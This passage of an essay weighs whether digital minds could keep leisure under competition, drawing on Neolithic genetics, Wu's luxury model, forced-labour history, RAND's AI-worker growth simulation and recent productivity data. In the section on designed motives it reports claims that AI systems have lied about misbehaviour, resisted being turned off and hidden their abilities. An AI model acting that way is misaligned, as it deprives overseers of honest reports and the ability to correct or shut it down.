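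Without the adjustment for extinction, the bound falls below 1 per cent if, for example, each of the three probabilities is 0.2. That means being 80 per cent confident of a world government, of strong coordination if there is no world government, and of a defensive advantage if both are missing. The actual chance of an evolutionary future could still be much higher, because a world government might decide not to restrain competition, or might try and fail. If an evolutionary future still had a 30 per cent chance whenever at least one of the three conditions held, the first set of invented figures would give a total of about 45 per cent instead of 21.

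The bound measures the loss of choice, which can differ from the loss of leisure. A future nobody chose could still include plenty of rest if rest made minds more productive. A society might also keep its leisure without any of the three conditions by saving more than its rivals, provided nobody took its property. That is a big assumption in a world without a common government, reliable agreements or good defences.

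### The dangers of suppressing competition

An authority strong enough to protect leisure could also abolish it. Shulman points out that loyal copies could enforce a liberal constitution or maintain a permanent totalitarian state. Bostrom accepts that creating a singleton could increase the risk of a permanent, worldwide oppressive regime. A mind with enough capital can refuse to work in a market, but under a world tyranny it would lose that freedom and have nowhere to escape to.

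Such a regime might be unusually stable. Assadi quotes an argument by the economist Bryan Caplan that a worldwide totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that its rulers would see no better society to make them doubt their own. They could keep power by forbidding all change, which is easier than working out which changes are dangerous. Hanson thinks even a well-meaning world government, having no competitors, might suffer the kind of "rot" that affects ageing organisms, firms, legal systems and software.

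Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require considerable control over minds that value only expansion, but the control needed frightens him. It might include bans on creating certain minds and limits on reproduction, technology, military power and the settlement of space. He compares a society that imposes such controls to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children so that they could not overthrow him. Supporters tend to imagine the version they would like best, but they might get a tyranny, or a world run like a bad monopoly, which grows incompetent and prevents anyone from trying something better. The controls would also have to let people learn and change their minds while stopping the changes that favour expansion, and he is unsure whether anyone could do that.

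Assadi adds that if competition has shaped history more than deliberate choice has, it should be hard to stop deliberately. He suggests that it may be more promising to promote agreements between states than a world government. Narrow agreements would need less surveillance than broad ones. If states agreed only to respect one another's existing property, they would prevent displacement but allow dilution. To prevent dilution too, they would have to limit growth or share its proceeds, and someone would have to monitor every factory that could build computers.

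Liberal societies have done well against dictatorships for about a century, but Carlsmith thinks that is too short a trial to show which political arrangements are the most competitive. If he is right, their record is weak evidence that leaving competition alone is safer.

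## What history shows about more and less productive societies

About 8,600 years ago, farmers from western Anatolia and the Aegean began moving into a Europe of hunter-gatherers. Assadi uses the spread of farming as his main historical example of an outcome that nobody chose. In his account, farming produced more food from the same land, so farmers became more numerous and tended to win fights with hunter-gatherers over territory. He calls this "at least a plausible interpretation" of results such as those of a 1991 study by Robert Sokal and colleagues. Sokal's team had to infer ancient migrations from the genes of living Europeans, but geneticists can now read the DNA of the farmers and foragers themselves.

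### Farmers and foragers

Farming could have spread because farmers moved and displaced foragers, or because foragers copied them, in which case the foragers' descendants would have stayed on the land. *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating* (LaPolice, Williams and Huber, 2025) simulates farmers who spread across a map of Europe, mate among themselves and occasionally teach a forager to farm. It then estimates the rate of teaching that best matches the ancestry of 618 people who lived between 8,500 and 5,000 years ago.

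At the edge of the farmed area, only about one farmer in 1,000 converted a forager to farming in any given year. The rate stayed between about 0.7 and 1.3 per 1,000 when the researchers changed the map, the farmers' routes or the period studied. Farming advanced by roughly a kilometre a year, and converts added only about half a per cent to that speed.

Even a little teaching has a large effect on ancestry, because the descendants of a convert to farming at the edge of the expansion farm and advance with everyone else. In the simulations, at rates above three conversions per 1,000 farmers a year, the original farmers contributed less than half of the final population's ancestry across most of the map. Their actual contribution was above 75 per cent. Intermarriage leaves the same genetic pattern as teaching, so the data cannot separate the two, but both must have been rare.

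Foragers lived alongside the incoming farmers for some time. Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues (2025), in *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion*, compared simulations with 67 high-quality ancient genomes from the route between Anatolia and central Europe. They estimate that farmers were about five times as numerous as foragers, judging by genetic diversity, but that the two groups competed for only about a fifth of their resources. Farmers may have settled on land that foragers hardly used. In each place, mixing between the groups seems to have increased for about 1,750 years after the farmers arrived, with a plausible range of 50 to 3,400 years.

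Some forager populations persisted much longer. *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion* (Olalde, Altena and colleagues, 2026) studies 112 people from the wetlands, rivers and coasts of the Netherlands, Belgium and western Germany. The farming methods of the time did not suit this landscape, and people there kept hunting and fishing while growing some crops. About half of their ancestry still came from hunter-gatherers 3,000 years after that proportion had fallen in most of Europe. All 43 of the earlier men in the study carried male lineages typical of foragers, while most of the female lineages came from farmers. Forager communities had apparently taken in farming women, who may have brought their knowledge of farming with them.

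The refuge ended after about 2500 BCE, when people who used Bell Beaker pottery replaced at least 82 per cent of the local ancestry. Their descendants then replaced 90 per cent or more of the ancestry in Great Britain. The people there were already farmers, so adopting the more productive way of life had not protected them from the next group of migrants.

In North Africa, more of the foragers' descendants survived. *Northwest African Neolithic initiated by migrants from Iberia and Levant* (2023) uses nine ancient genomes to argue that European migrants brought farming to the region and that local groups then quickly took it up. Lipson, Ringbauer and colleagues (2025), in *High continuity of forager ancestry in the Neolithic of the eastern Maghreb*, report that forager ancestry also persisted further east. But the survivors became farmers or herders, so they did not escape the competition.

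### Whether the farmers were worse off

Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, since nobody had the power to choose farming for humanity. Even if some group had foreseen the consequences and agreed to go on foraging, its neighbours' growing populations would have threatened its land.

The evidence that farmers were less healthy comes mostly from their skeletons. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) examined the skeletons of 407 men and women from central and southeastern Europe and found that growth suffered after farming arrived and took about 6,000 years to recover. According to *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* (2021), most studies since the 1980s have found that people became shorter when they took up farming,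 though in a few places height stayed the same or rose slightly. Farmers ate a narrower range of foods, faced a greater risk of famine and caught more diseases in their permanent settlements.

However, skeletons became shorter partly because shorter people replaced taller ones, not only because of poor health. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* (2017) uses genes alone to estimate how tall ancient people would have been, and finds that this predicted height fell sharply when farming arrived.

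*Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* (2023) suggests another reason for the small bodies of early farmers in the central Mediterranean. Women had children at shorter intervals, and their bodies may have put energy into reproduction that would otherwise have gone into growth. A lineage of emulations would face a similar choice between living well and making more copies. There is no comparable evidence about leisure, because working hours can't be determined from bones. The common claim that foragers had more free time depends largely on studies of recent foragers, who may not have lived as prehistoric ones did.

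### Bread and flowers

The economist Lemin Wu has tried to explain why living standards rose so little for thousands of years after the invention of farming. The usual explanation comes from Thomas Malthus. When people produce more food, more of their children survive, and the larger population divides the extra food until everyone is as poor as before. In *If Not Malthusian, Then Why?* (2015), Wu accepts this argument for food but points out that it does not apply to everything people enjoy. He calls goods that feed population growth "bread" and goods that only make life better "flowers". Leisure that adds nothing to output would be a flower.

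In Wu's model, people spend a share *β* of their land and labour on flowers and the rest on bread. Let *A* be their productivity in making bread, *B* their productivity in making flowers, and *x̄* the amount of bread per person at which births equal deaths. Once the population has adjusted, the standard of living is

*U* = *x̄* × [(*B*/*A*) × *β*/(1 − *β*)]^*β*.

How well off each person is depends only on the ratio of *B* to *A*, so if both double, the population grows and each person is no better off. If *β* is 0.5 and *B* alone doubles, people become 41 per cent better off. If *A* alone doubles, they become 29 per cent worse off, because there are more of them and each has fewer flowers. The potato had something like this effect in Ireland, where the population grew rapidly and became extremely poor before the famine of 1845.

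Producing flowers instead of bread reduces the population. If doubling the workforce on fixed land raises output by about 41 per cent, as it does under one of Wu's illustrative values, a society that devotes a fifth of its land and labour to flowers supports only 64 per cent as many people as one that produces only bread. The people it does support live better, and in Wu's account the loss falls on those who die or are never born.

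This creates a puzzle, because people could have grown steadily richer if the technology for making luxuries had improved faster than farming technology. Wu estimates that farming technology improved about thirty-fold between the beginnings of agriculture and the Industrial Revolution. For living standards to stay flat, luxury technology must have improved by the same factor, but he sees several reasons to expect it to have improved faster. For example, craftsmen could divide their work more finely than farmers and could more easily keep a profitable invention secret.

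His solution is that people move towards flowers and take their knowledge of bread with them. Suppose one village discovers a better way to grow flowers. Outsiders move in until life there is no better than anywhere else. The crowded villagers now have so little bread that deaths exceed births, and more immigrants replace them. The newcomers bring the techniques and tastes of villages that specialise in bread, while few people leave to spread knowledge of flowers. European cities worked in roughly this way. Between 1600 and 1650, deaths exceeded births in the cities of northern Europe by 0.33 per cent of the population each year, but the cities grew because people kept arriving from the countryside.

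Wu tested the idea by simulating a hundred regions in which luxury technology tended to improve twice as fast as food technology. Average living standards rose about tenfold in 10,000 years without migrants to carry techniques between regions, but showed no upward trend with them, even when only one person in 1,000 moved each year to a neighbouring region that was twice as rich. Weak migration is enough because it lets regions diverge more, which gives people more reason to move and makes their techniques more different when they do. In a version where people learned only from newcomers with better techniques, living standards rose for about 20,000 years before levelling off.

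War could have the same effect more quickly, by leading rulers to force changes on their people. In the fourth century BCE, the reformer Shang Yang made the Chinese kingdom of Qin punish commerce, restrict entertainment and reward farming. Qin's people were poor, but it defeated its six rivals and united China. King Wu-Ling of Zhao ordered his men to give up their wide sleeves and long robes for trousers so that they could fight on horseback.

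The Song dynasty ruled one of the richest societies of its time, but its wealth did not secure it against invasion. It paid annual tribute to its northern neighbour, Liao, to keep the peace, which lasted more than a century. Then the Jurchens conquered Liao and, two years later, took the Song capital.

### How far the parallel goes

Wu admits that his theory is partly a tautology. He defines a luxury as something that helps individuals but reduces their group's ability to grow and compete, so competition between groups must work against it. The theory needs independent evidence about which goods were luxuries and how strongly selection acted on them. Wu has some for England before 1800, where cheaper barley and oats affected birth and death rates, while the price of most other goods had little effect on either.

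The stagnation itself is also disputed. Gregory Clark's book *A Farewell to Alms* describes an unchanging standard of living before 1800, but Clark reports that reviewers objected that incomes did rise between the Stone Age and 1800. Wu cites estimates that income per person in England doubled between 1270 and 1700. In an abstract that appeared in Equitable Growth's *Morning Must-Read*, he and three co-authors argue that living standards could keep improving through entertainment even while food limited the population. If living standards did improve, selection against luxuries was weaker than in Wu's simulations.

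Historical examples of wealthy societies falling to poor invaders have other explanations too. Civil wars and epidemics had weakened Rome before the invasions, and Rome had conquered many poorer peoples while it was rich. A list of such defeats also leaves out the poor societies that wealthy ones defeated.

The societies that lost in Wu's story were also the more productive ones by most modern measures. Song furnaces made as much iron as all of Europe would in 1700. These societies lost because their wealth per person did not give them enough soldiers or settlers. An economy of digital minds could turn any kind of income into population by buying hardware to run more minds. Ticket sales from a virtual concert would pay for that hardware just as well as income from a power station, so the concert would count as "bread", and only enjoyment that earned nothing would still count as a "flower".

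Wu distinguishes luxuries that everybody wants from "provincial" ones that appeal only within a particular culture. Provincial luxuries might help a leisured society because they attract no migrants, so migration does not erode them. A digital society whose members spent their time on games that outsiders found dull would have fewer newcomers to change its habits, though it would still grow more slowly than its rivals.

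### Rich countries that work less

Europeans now take much more time off than Americans, yet Americans have not displaced them. The table gives OECD figures for 2023, with hours rounded to the nearest ten and output per hour adjusted for price differences.

| Country | Hours per worker in 2023 | Output per hour compared with the United States |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,800 | The same |
| Italy | 1,730 | About a fifth lower |
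| France | 1,500 | Within about a tenth |
| Denmark | 1,380 | Slightly higher |
| Germany | 1,340 | Within about a tenth |

The OECD warns that countries measure hours differently, so the figures are better for following trends than for comparing countries in a given year. Germany's average is low partly because many people there work part-time. Even so, the gap with the United States is large. If the average American's working year counts as full use, the average German worker is idle for about a quarter of it.

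Giving up a quarter of the hours has not marginalised Germany, mainly because, when people do the work, shorter hours reduce the level of output but not its growth rate. Germany can also use nearly all the technology that Americans invent. This sharing is imperfect, as American output per hour has grown faster than most of western Europe's since the mid-1990s, but Italy has fallen behind despite its long hours.

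Americans also do not turn their extra output into more Americans. Families in rich countries have few children, and a child takes about two decades to become a worker. To see how much this matters, suppose that both countries could buy adult workers with their output, as an economy of digital minds could. If the American workforce grew by 10 per cent a year and growth were proportional to hours, the German workforce would grow by about 7.4 per cent. Starting from equal numbers, there would be 13 American workers for every German after a century. (The growth rates are invented and compounded continuously.)

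Military protection may also have helped. For most of the time that European working hours were falling, American forces helped to defend western Europe, and Britain and France had their own nuclear weapons, so having a smaller economy did not leave a country open to invasion. In 2025, NATO members agreed to raise defence and related spending to 5 per cent of output by 2035. If Europeans work longer to pay for this, they will be responding to a much milder form of the pressure that Qin's neighbours faced.

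Assadi thinks modern experience may make competition look weaker than it will be in the long run. Economies have been growing faster than populations, so people can keep practices that put them at a disadvantage. He gives the example of countries restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though nuclear power is generally safer. If growth eventually slows as technology approaches the limits set by physics, a growing population could bring people back to subsistence. In his interview with Hear This Idea, he acknowledges that human populations may not keep growing, but thinks digital minds might keep multiplying because they are easy to copy.

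His other argument is that modern technology changes so quickly that a successful practice may be out of date before selection has had time to spread it. Whether this would protect a leisured digital society depends on how quickly its rivals could copy themselves. If a lineage could go through a hundred rounds of copying before the next important invention, selection would again have plenty of time.

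### Coerced and free labour

Working people as hard as possible has often made their owners rich without making their societies productive. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, a short account of Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib's economic argument, cites research by Markevich and Zhuravskaya on the end of Russian serfdom in 1861. Emancipation raised industrial output by between 39 and 86 per cent and total output by nearly 18 per cent.

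Forced labour can lower living standards long after it ends. Between 1573 and 1812, Spain's colonial *mita* system required communities in part of the Andes to send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines. In a 2010 study, the economist Melissa Dell compared places just inside and just outside the old *mita* boundary. Household consumption was still about 25 per cent lower inside it, almost two centuries after the system ended. She traces part of the difference to land ownership and roads, so the gap reflects the lasting effects of the institution more than the productivity of forced miners.

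Goldstein and Salib's other examples are harder to interpret. East German energy workers produced less than half as much as West German ones, but they also had worse equipment, and central planning affected far more than workers' freedom. Small private plots in the Soviet Union covered about 3 per cent of the sown land but supplied a large share of the country's food. Families used the plots for vegetables, eggs and meat, which are worth more per hectare than grain, and often fed their animals fodder from the collective farms.

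Coercion could also raise output in some kinds of work. In *Time on the Cross* (1974), Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman estimated that slave farms in the American South produced about a third more than free Northern farms from the same inputs. They attributed this to gangs that worked at a pace free workers would not accept. Critics replied that the figures came from a year of exceptional demand for cotton. If Fogel and Engerman were right, force worked best where an overseer could easily see how much each person did.

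Goldstein and Salib think unfree AI workers would cause the same problems as unfree human ones. They discuss systems with human-level intelligence that make long-term plans and have some goals their owners do not share. Such a system would have little reason to work hard or invent anything if its owner kept everything it produced. It could not move to the job where it was most useful. OpenAI, for example, would be unlikely to let its best models work as researchers for Anthropic. The system also could not make a binding promise or pay for damage it caused, so strangers would find it hard to do business with it.

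One proposal would give AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue those who harm them. Companies might still profit from creating these systems by taking a share of their earnings. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue for such rights on security grounds. Humans and AI systems with conflicting goals could end up fighting, and rights that let them trade would give both sides something to lose by fighting.

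 Humans and AI systems with conflicting goals could end up fighting, and rights that let them trade would give both sides something to lose.

Under the proposal, AI workers would keep some of what they produced, leaving a smaller share for humans. Goldstein and Salib imagine AIs consuming half of all resources. Humans would still have more than in an economy of unfree AI once faster growth had made total output more than twice as large as in that economy. If rights raised annual growth by 2 percentage points, this would take about 35 years. But if rights raised output only once, by the 18 per cent that followed Russian emancipation, humans would have 59 per cent of what they would have had with unfree AI, and would never catch up. The Russian figures do not show whether freedom would raise growth permanently.

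Even a single gain in productivity could allow some leisure. If free minds produced 18 per cent more per machine than unfree ones, an economy that used free minds could leave about 15 per cent of its hardware idle and still match a rival that used unfree minds and reinvested the same share of its output. A society that treated its workers well could therefore let them rest for about one hour in seven without falling behind.

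### Workers whose motives someone designs

This advantage depends on AI workers wanting something other than their work. Slaveholders could not change what people wanted, so they used threats and surveillance. A developer who could create a mind that wanted to do its job well would not need wages or punishment to make it work. Such a mind would also have no reason to hide its inventions from its owner. Shulman's loyal copies and Bostrom's joyful workers are examples.

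Goldstein and Salib reply that nobody knows how to build such minds reliably. They note that existing AI systems have lied about their misbehaviour, resisted being turned off and hidden their abilities, and they expect AI systems to be harder and more expensive to coerce than people. As long as this remains true, an economy that paid its AI workers might well outproduce one that tried to force them. The advantage would shrink as developers got better at choosing what their systems wanted, and competition would give developers a strong reason to improve.

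Other parts of the argument might still hold. An owner could still keep a brilliant researcher answering customers' questions, to deny it to a competitor or because the owner did not know how good it was. Markets solve some of this problem without giving the worker any rights, since companies rent out trucks and computers to whoever will pay most. The owner of a digital mind could do the same, and could ask the mind which job would earn the most. Liability could fall on the owner or another responsible person, as in the proposal for legal interlocks. Rights would then matter most where owners had reasons to keep their workers out of the best jobs, or where only the worker could make a promise that others would trust.

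The historical evidence applies better to emulations, at least at first, because they would begin with human motives. A copied engineer who learned that she would never own anything might well stop trying. But her operator, unlike a slaveholder, could search among thousands of volunteers for someone who did not mind and copy that person instead.

Economic rights also would not guarantee leisure. They would protect a mind from an employer who would not let it rest, but not from competition with free minds that preferred to work and charged less.

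### What copying changes

In all the human examples, new workers took many years to grow up, so farmers' advantage over foragers built up over generations. During that time, the two groups could intermarry, trade and find separate places to live.

Parents also passed their way of life to their children less reliably than a digital mind would pass its own to its copies. On the Rhine and Meuse, for example, farming women joined forager communities. But a digital society could change its way of life very quickly by altering its existing minds, and we have no historical case from which to estimate how often this would happen.

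The wetland foragers show how difficult it is to apply historical timing to digital minds. Their ancestry persisted for 3,000 years longer than in most of Europe, or about 120 human generations. If a refuge lasts for a set number of its rivals' generations, a similar one would protect a leisured society for only four months against minds that copied themselves daily. If it lasts until someone invents a way to use the land, its duration depends on the speed of research. People in the western and central Netherlands began to farm more intensively around 3000 BCE, when the plough arrived, and the Bell Beaker migrants came about 500 years later. Human generations and inventions both came so slowly that nobody can tell which determined how long the refuge lasted.

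## Simulated and measured growth from AI labour

No past society could copy its workers, but economists can simulate one that does. In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, written for the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2025) compares two imaginary economies that are identical in 2025. In "Agent World", AI systems can do any human job and multiply. In "Tool World", they only assist people.

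### RAND's two economies

Output in the agent economy is

*Y* = *K*^0.35 × [*T*(*H* + *wD*)]^0.65,

where *K* is ordinary capital, *T* is technology, *H* is the number of human workers, *D* is the number of AI workers, and *w* is the number of people whose work one AI worker can do. In the tool economy, *D* is zero.

In Sytsma's model, the number of AI workers depends on how much computing hardware the economy has bought. The price of computing falls by 15 per cent a year until it reaches a hundredth of its 2025 level. From some year between 2026 and 2030, falling prices also raise the number of AI workers that each unit of hardware supports. This increase represents AI systems helping to create more AI systems.

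Technology comes from research, which gets harder as knowledge accumulates. Tools make each human researcher 10 to 90 per cent more productive. AI workers do research on their own, and each does the work of 1 to 20 human researchers.

Sytsma takes figures such as population growth and capital's share of income from statistics and earlier research. Nobody has data on workers that copy themselves, so the ranges for AI are very wide, and Sytsma labels some of them "pure speculation". In the model, for example, one AI worker can replace between 1 and 10 people in production, and the economy spends between 0.3 and 10 per cent of its output on computing. Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times up to 2045, drawing a new random combination of values each time (a Monte Carlo simulation).

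| Economy | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year | Mean output in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| AI as a tool | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| AI workers | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

The agent economy grew an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster than the tool economy (median 2.6). By 2045 it was about 3.6 times as large on average. Sytsma rounds this ratio to "nearly four" in one place and "three" in others.

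A gap of 3.8 percentage points, with one economy growing at 5.8 per cent a year and the other at 2.0, would normally make the first about 2.1 times as large after 20 years. The average ratio is higher, at 3.6, because growth exploded in a few runs and left the agent economy several orders of magnitude ahead. The median gap implies a ratio of about 1.65. If these two economies made up the whole world, the tool economy would still produce about 38 per cent of world output at that ratio, compared with 22 per cent at the average ratio.

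### What the comparison assumes

Sytsma acknowledges that the direction of the result is unsurprising. By definition, the size of the human population limits growth in the tool economy, and AI workers remove that limit in the agent economy. The simulations can therefore only help estimate the size of the gap.

The simulated tool economy also gets less from its tools than a real one might. Its tools raise output only by helping researchers, so a lawyer or nurse who uses AI gets no direct benefit, and the boost to researchers does not grow as AI improves. A real society that had excellent software but refused to create AI workers could do considerably better.

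Even so, the tool economy grew faster in about 2 per cent of runs, by an average of 0.1 percentage points a year. In these runs, the agent economy had few AI workers, and they were not much better than people. The research equations may also have contributed, because they give the boost from tools only to researchers in the tool economy, although Sytsma describes tools as available in both. A real economy with AI workers would presumably keep its tools, so it might fall behind less often.

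A tool economy also differs from a leisured one in that it has no digital minds to rest and all its hardware is at work. A leisured economy could have as many AI workers as its rival and give some of them time off, which would lower *D* in Sytsma's production formula. If AI workers do nearly all the work, resting a fifth of them immediately cuts output by about 14 per cent (0.8^0.65 ≈ 0.86). If they do half the work, the cut is about 7 per cent. The leisured economy would then have less to invest and fewer researchers, but it would still have far more labour than the tool economy.

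Better software could make up for that much leisure. The number of AI workers that a unit of computing can support affected the growth gap more than any other uncertain value, and Sytsma's range for it spans a factor of 1,000. Resting a fifth of AI workers has the same effect as needing 25 per cent more computing for each one at work. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, cites an estimate that better algorithms make AI models three times as efficient every year. At that pace, they would offset the extra 25 per cent in less than three months.

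Sytsma may have been too cautious about this value. The calculation starts from an estimate that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second and works an average of 5.7 hours a day. Even the most efficient AI workers in the simulations need about 400 times as much computing as that. If AI workers came close to the brain's efficiency, the gap between the two economies would probably be much wider.

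Growth rose sharply only in runs where AI did nearly all the research. When AI workers made up less than a quarter of researchers, the agent economy gained little. When they made up at least 90 per cent, its annual growth was 25 or more percentage points higher than the tool economy's by 2045. Sytsma suggests that economies that only partly adopt AI researchers may miss most of the benefits. But AI came to dominate research in the runs where AI workers were cheap and plentiful, so the comparison is weak evidence about an economy that has cheap AI workers and chooses to rest some of them.

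Sytsma assumes that AI workers are safe and do what people want. The model leaves out the disruption of replacing human workers, the distribution of income and any explicit limit on energy. The two economies do not trade, copy each other's technology or fight, though Davidson's analysis suggests that these interactions could determine how far apart they end up. Sytsma also measures success by total output, so the AI workers' own lives do not count.

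A society might still prefer to do without AI workers. Sytsma estimates that the benefits of staying with tools would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's output to make up for the growth lost by 2045, depending on the society's attitude to risk. Sytsma has safety in mind, but a society could also value restraint because it objects to creating minds for work. Enabling AI workers to start multiplying one year earlier is worth about 60 per cent of a year's output, which would give governments a strong reason to hurry.

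### Bottlenecks

Sytsma assumes that AI workers can replace people in every task. If some tasks still need people, those tasks can hold back the rest of the economy. As an illustration, suppose that output is

*Y* = 1/(0.1/*H* + 0.9/*D*),

where *H* is human work, *D* is digital work, and both start at 1. Each kind of work becomes less useful as it outgrows the other. With *H* fixed at 1, output can never reach 10, however many digital minds there are.

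| Digital work available | Output if all digital minds work | Output if a fifth of them rest | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 18% |
| 10 | 5.26 | 4.71 | 11% |
| 100 | 9.17 | 8.99 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 9.91 | 9.89 | 0.2% |

A bottleneck that slows growth thus also reduces the output lost when digital minds rest. Once digital work has grown a thousandfold, a society can rest a fifth of its digital minds and lose almost no output. If people worked a fifth less instead, output would fall by about 20 per cent.

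The economist Benjamin Jones, who wrote with Philippe Aghion and Charles Jones about automating every task, expects bottlenecks to persist. In 2021 he gave several reasons to doubt Davidson's argument that AI might raise growth to 30 per cent a year this century. One is that when a technology makes something cheap, it becomes a smaller part of the economy. A single combine harvester in Illinois has harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours, but farming has shrunk from about half of American output to a couple of per cent. The economy is left with work that machines have not made much faster. Self-driving cars could replace every driver without getting passengers to their destinations any sooner, and more cars might only cause more traffic.

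Research also has bottlenecks. If an AI system needs a larger particle collider to test its theories, it may have to wait years for one. During that time, more digital physicists would add little, so the existing ones could rest with almost no loss to physics. The economy would still lose output if their hardware sat idle when it could do other useful work.

Jones also wrote that machine learning was nowhere close to taking over general cognitive functions, which now looks wrong. Carollo and colleagues cite the apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, as an example of how AI tools already seem to be speeding up research. But Jones's argument about bottlenecks does not depend on that judgement, because better mathematics does not by itself speed up physical processes such as a train journey or the healing of a broken leg.

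Davidson replied that output could grow enormously without new kinds of infrastructure. Some people already consume more than $1 million a year, while average world output per person is about $10,000. Giving everyone that much would multiply output by 100. AI experts could also provide medical, legal or teaching help to as many people as wanted it, and could direct robots or less skilled workers in factories. He accepted that these services would eventually become so plentiful that they made up a smaller share of the economy, but thought the gains before then could be very large.

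More recent models differ over how long bottlenecks would last. In Restrepo's 2025 model, growing computing power eventually makes it worthwhile to automate all the work that growth depends on. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, who call the tasks that hold an economy back "weak links", expect automation to speed up growth only gradually over several decades. If both are partly right, an economy that let digital minds spend their time on leisure might give up little growth for a long time, but much more once the last important bottleneck had gone.

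### Growth measured so far

American productivity growth still looks more like that of Sytsma's tool economy. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts growth in output per hour outside farming at 2.4 per cent over the year to the third quarter of 2026. Growth has averaged 2.3 per cent a year since the end of 2019, well above the 1.5 per cent of the previous business cycle but close to the 2.2 per cent average since 1947.

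In the third quarter alone, US output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent, the fastest since 2020. The bureau had previously estimated 3.6 per cent. The growth could be an early sign of something larger, but Mutikani (2026) notes in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* that quarterly figures are volatile.

Economists disagree about how much AI has raised productivity. Carollo and colleagues conclude that its effect has been small, because the recent improvement in productivity mostly began before generative AI spread and most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They expect larger effects later. In *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, Ma (2026) reports a more optimistic view, that firms have started to benefit from earlier investment. Economists call this pattern a J-curve, in which productivity falls while workers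 learn to use a new technology, then rises once they have learned.

The Harvard economist Jason Furman thinks all these stages exist at once. In an interview with the Chinese business newspaper Yicai (冯 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*), he describes some firms that have hired people to experiment with AI but have not yet benefited, a majority that have not really adopted it, and perhaps a tenth that have already gained a lot. He estimates that AI may have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. He expects annual productivity growth to rise from 1.5 to about 2.5 per cent, rather than the 10 per cent some in Silicon Valley hope for. After 20 years, an economy with this faster growth would be about 22 per cent larger than one without it, a much smaller gap than in Sytsma's average run. The economist Ilian Mihov, interviewed for the same article, sees no AI miracle in the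 figures.

Building data centres can raise output before AI does any useful work. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates this effect using the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy. Spending on data centres and their equipment has reached about 2.5 per cent of output, but the buildout has raised output by only about 0.3 per cent, or 0.6 per cent when combined with the accompanying stock market boom. Furman assumes that three quarters of the extra investment goes on imports, which do not count towards American output. The estimates exclude any productivity gains from AI. Furman sees signs of such gains but calls them "debatable and not large".

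The imports also complicate the simplest growth models, in which an economy's own machines build its next machines. The United States leads in AI but buys most of its AI hardware from abroad, so its digital workforce can grow only as fast as foreign factories supply that hardware.

Investment on the scale of Sytsma's scenarios is already happening. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* projects that the AI buildout will average 3.63 per cent of American output a year from 2025 to 2032. That is well within Sytsma's range of 0.3 to 10 per cent, although the range covers only computing and the projection also includes buildings and power systems. But the economy still lacks AI workers that can replace people in every kind of work.

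AI companies should be among the first places where AI workers speed up progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own progress had not accelerated significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, so the AI seems to have been more a tool than an independent worker. Faridi (2026), in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement For Latest AI Capability*, reports that a month later DeepMind's chief described AI's help in improving its successors as a significant factor in the company's stronger position. Both statements could be true if AI now does much of the research but each further improvement takes more research than the last.

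Comparing countries would test more directly whether economies that use AI labour outgrow those that do not, but the effect is probably too small at present to detect this way. Furman's estimate of half a percentage point since 2019 is less than a tenth of a point a year, and national growth rates often differ by far more than that because of energy prices, public spending or migration. If the estimate is right and AI's contribution is proportional to the amount of AI at work, resting a fifth of all AI systems would have slowed American productivity growth by less than 0.02 percentage points a year.

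### Work and leisure in chatbot use

Economists at OpenAI and Harvard found that about 73 per cent of messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans in June 2025 were unrelated to work, up from 53 per cent a year earlier. The chatbot's time is still productive in these conversations, as a musician's is at a concert. When someone asks for a recipe or a bedtime story, the person is at leisure, but the chatbot is producing something that the person wants and that OpenAI can charge for.

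Message counts are also a poor measure of how much computing each activity uses. An AI agent that spends hours on a program may use far more than a chatbot that answers one question. In an invented example, people send 100 chat messages, 73 of them unrelated to work, and an agent does one programming task that uses as much computing as 1,000 messages. Less than 7 per cent of the computing is then unrelated to work. The consumer-plan figures also leave out companies that pay for AI through business accounts.

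Spare capacity in data centres is no better as a measure of digital leisure, because an idle computer isn't running a mind. True leisure among present AI systems must take up only a tiny share of the hardware.

### When experts expect digital minds

The largest share of such leisure would depend on minds that may not exist yet. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people about digital minds in February and March 2025. Respondents included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 experts in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The other four claimed no specific expertise.

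The questionnaire in *Forecasting Digital Minds Takeoff Scenarios* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) describes digital minds as "computer systems capable of subjective experiences". Participants had to count only those with at least roughly as much capacity to benefit or suffer as a typical human. The forecasts therefore exclude highly capable AI workers that feel nothing, and concern something close to digital persons rather than digital labour in general.

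Participants gave a median answer of 73 per cent to the question "How likely is it that digital minds will ever be created?" Their median probabilities were 20 per cent by 2030, 40 per cent by 2040, 50 per cent by 2050 and 65 per cent by 2100. Many allowed for the possibility that a catastrophe would come first.

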